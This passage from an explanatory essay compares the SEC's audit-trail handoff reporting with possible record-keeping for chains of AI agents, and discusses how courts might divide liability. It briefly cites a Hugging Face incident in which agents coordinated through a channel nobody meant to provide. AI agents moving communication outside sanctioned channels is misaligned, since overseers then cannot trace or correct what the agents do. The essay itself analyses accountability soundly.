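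| Shared order ID | R7731 | R7731 |
| Terms | Buy 500 XYZ at $20 or less | Buy 500 XYZ at $20 or less |
| Reporter's own order ID | A15 | B902 |

The database matches the two reports by date, sender, receiver, symbol and shared order ID. The last row connects this handoff to the next one. When B sends the order on to an exchange, it reports its own ID, B902, and a new shared ID that the exchange also reports. An investigator can then work back from the trade to B902, then to R7731 and A15, and finally to the investor, even if Broker A doesn't know which exchange B chose.

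If B had reported the shared ID as R7713, the database would have failed to match the two reports and flagged both. Brokers have to report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Under the plan the SEC approved in 2016, the database returned errors by noon that day, and firms had until 8 a.m. on the third trading day after the order to correct them.

The plan initially allowed an error rate of up to 5%. Rule 613 defines an error as a report that doesn't fully and accurately reflect what happened, which is broader than a failed match. If two brokers report the same wrong price, their reports will match, and if neither reports an order, there is nothing to match. Like the co-signed records described earlier, matching depends on at least one side being honest and careful.

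A 5% error rate would be a problem for long delegation chains. If each of the six handoffs in the invoice case had an independent 5% chance of a faulty record, all six records would be sound only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). About one investigation in four would begin with at least one faulty record, so the correction process matters as much as the original reports.

Running the database costs well over $100 million a year, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how exchanges and brokers should share the cost. Critics objected that a single store of information about millions of investors would be an obvious target for hackers. The SEC dropped the requirement to report Social Security numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it exempted most individual investors' names, addresses and birth years.

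### What would carry over to agents

Much of this design would work for agents. Cedar, Birch and Dale could each report what they sent and received. Each report would include one identifier shared by both sides of the handoff and another linking it to the next handoff. In the recruitment case, Birch would report that it had sent the application to Dale and received a translation, and Dale would report the same exchange. The chain would stay intact even if Cedar had no information about Dale. If Dale didn't report, Birch's unmatched record would show that a report was missing.

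Matching agents' handoffs would be harder than matching share orders. A share order has a few standard terms, such as the symbol, quantity and price, which software can compare field by field, but an agent's task is free text. Matching hashes would catch a message altered on the way but, as with the telephone rule, not an omission by an agent. If Birch's agent left the licence out of its summary, both handoffs would still match. By contrast, if a broker received an order for 500 shares and sent it on as an order for 5,000, comparing the quantities would show the change.

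The participants also differ, because brokers must register before they can trade, whereas anyone can offer an agent online. Regulators therefore know which brokers should be reporting and can punish those that don't. An orchestrator may also start thousands of copies of an agent that exist for a few minutes. A system for agents would probably have to register the companies that run them and require each company to track its own copies. It would still miss handoffs like those in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents used a channel that nobody had meant to provide.

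Privacy would be a bigger problem, too. Share orders reveal a person's investments, but messages between agents may contain entire job applications, medical notes or private emails. A central collector could hold only identifiers, times and hashes, while the companies kept the text. That would protect the applicant's data better, but an investigator would then depend on Birch and Dale to preserve the text and hand it over.

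Companies may not want such a system. An opinion article in the Observer, a US news site, describes a hypothetical case in which a prescription passes through several companies' agents and the wrong medicine arrives. Each company has a log showing it did nothing wrong, but none has a record of what passed between them. The article argues that companies resist a shared standard because a record that traces a handoff also shows who is to blame. It predicts that large customers will demand these records in their contracts before regulators require them, much as insurers and buyers pushed airlines to keep maintenance records. That seems plausible for customers such as banks or hospital chains, but a rejected job applicant has no contract with any of the companies through which to demand records.

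### Dividing the blame

Srinivasan argues that without a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff, someone harmed by a chain of agents would find it nearly impossible to show which agent caused the harm. A court would also have no evidence for dividing the fault between the companies. The existing law that Srinivasan reviews doesn't solve this:

- California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. It doesn't settle how several companies should share the blame.
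- Product liability law has rules for makers of finished products and makers of parts, but they assume that someone chose the parts in advance. An orchestrator may choose other companies' agents in the middle of a job.
- An employer can be liable for what its agents do, but a court first has to identify who authorised the action. That becomes difficult when agents delegate to each other across companies.

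"Nearly impossible" is too strong for some claimants. Suppose Alder sued Birch over the $48,000 invoice, because Birch ran the mail reader that dropped the telephone rule. Alder ran the orchestrator, so it could have kept its message to Birch and the summary that came back, and both would be strong evidence. The rejected job applicant has a much weaker case, because they have only the rejection.

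How much the applicant needs the records also depends on the rule for dividing liability, and Srinivasan mentions three options. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could recover the full amount from any one of the responsible companies. The companies would then use the handoff records to argue about their shares. Under proportional fault, each company pays only its own share, so a missing record could reduce what the applicant receives. The third option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it can prove otherwise. The company that starts the chain would then need good records to defend itself, which would counteract the reluctance that the Observer article describes. However, this rule could be unfair to a small developer whose larger suppliers refuse to share their logs.

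Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. That would be enough to tell whether Birch or Dale lost the forklift licence. The proposal doesn't cover who authorised the work or how to protect the record against later changes, and both would matter if the companies disagreed about what had happened. Srinivasan is also too optimistic in calling OpenTelemetry essentially the tracing infrastructure that liability analysis would require, because its spans don't include the instructions by default.

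Even perfect records may not allow blame to be divided fairly, given the impossibility theorem that Shah and Kathrotia cite, but the theorem applies only where the parties' actions feed back on each other. That is probably not true of the recruitment chain. The application goes from Cedar to Birch to Dale, the results come back, and nobody changes their behaviour in response, so a court with the right records could still find the party that dropped the licence. The message board in the Hugging Face incident looks more like the case the theorem describes, since hundreds of agents read each other's posts and adjusted their own plans. Records could show who posted what and who acted on it, but they couldn't supply a formula for dividing the blame, so legislators or the companies themselves would have to decide beforehand who pays.
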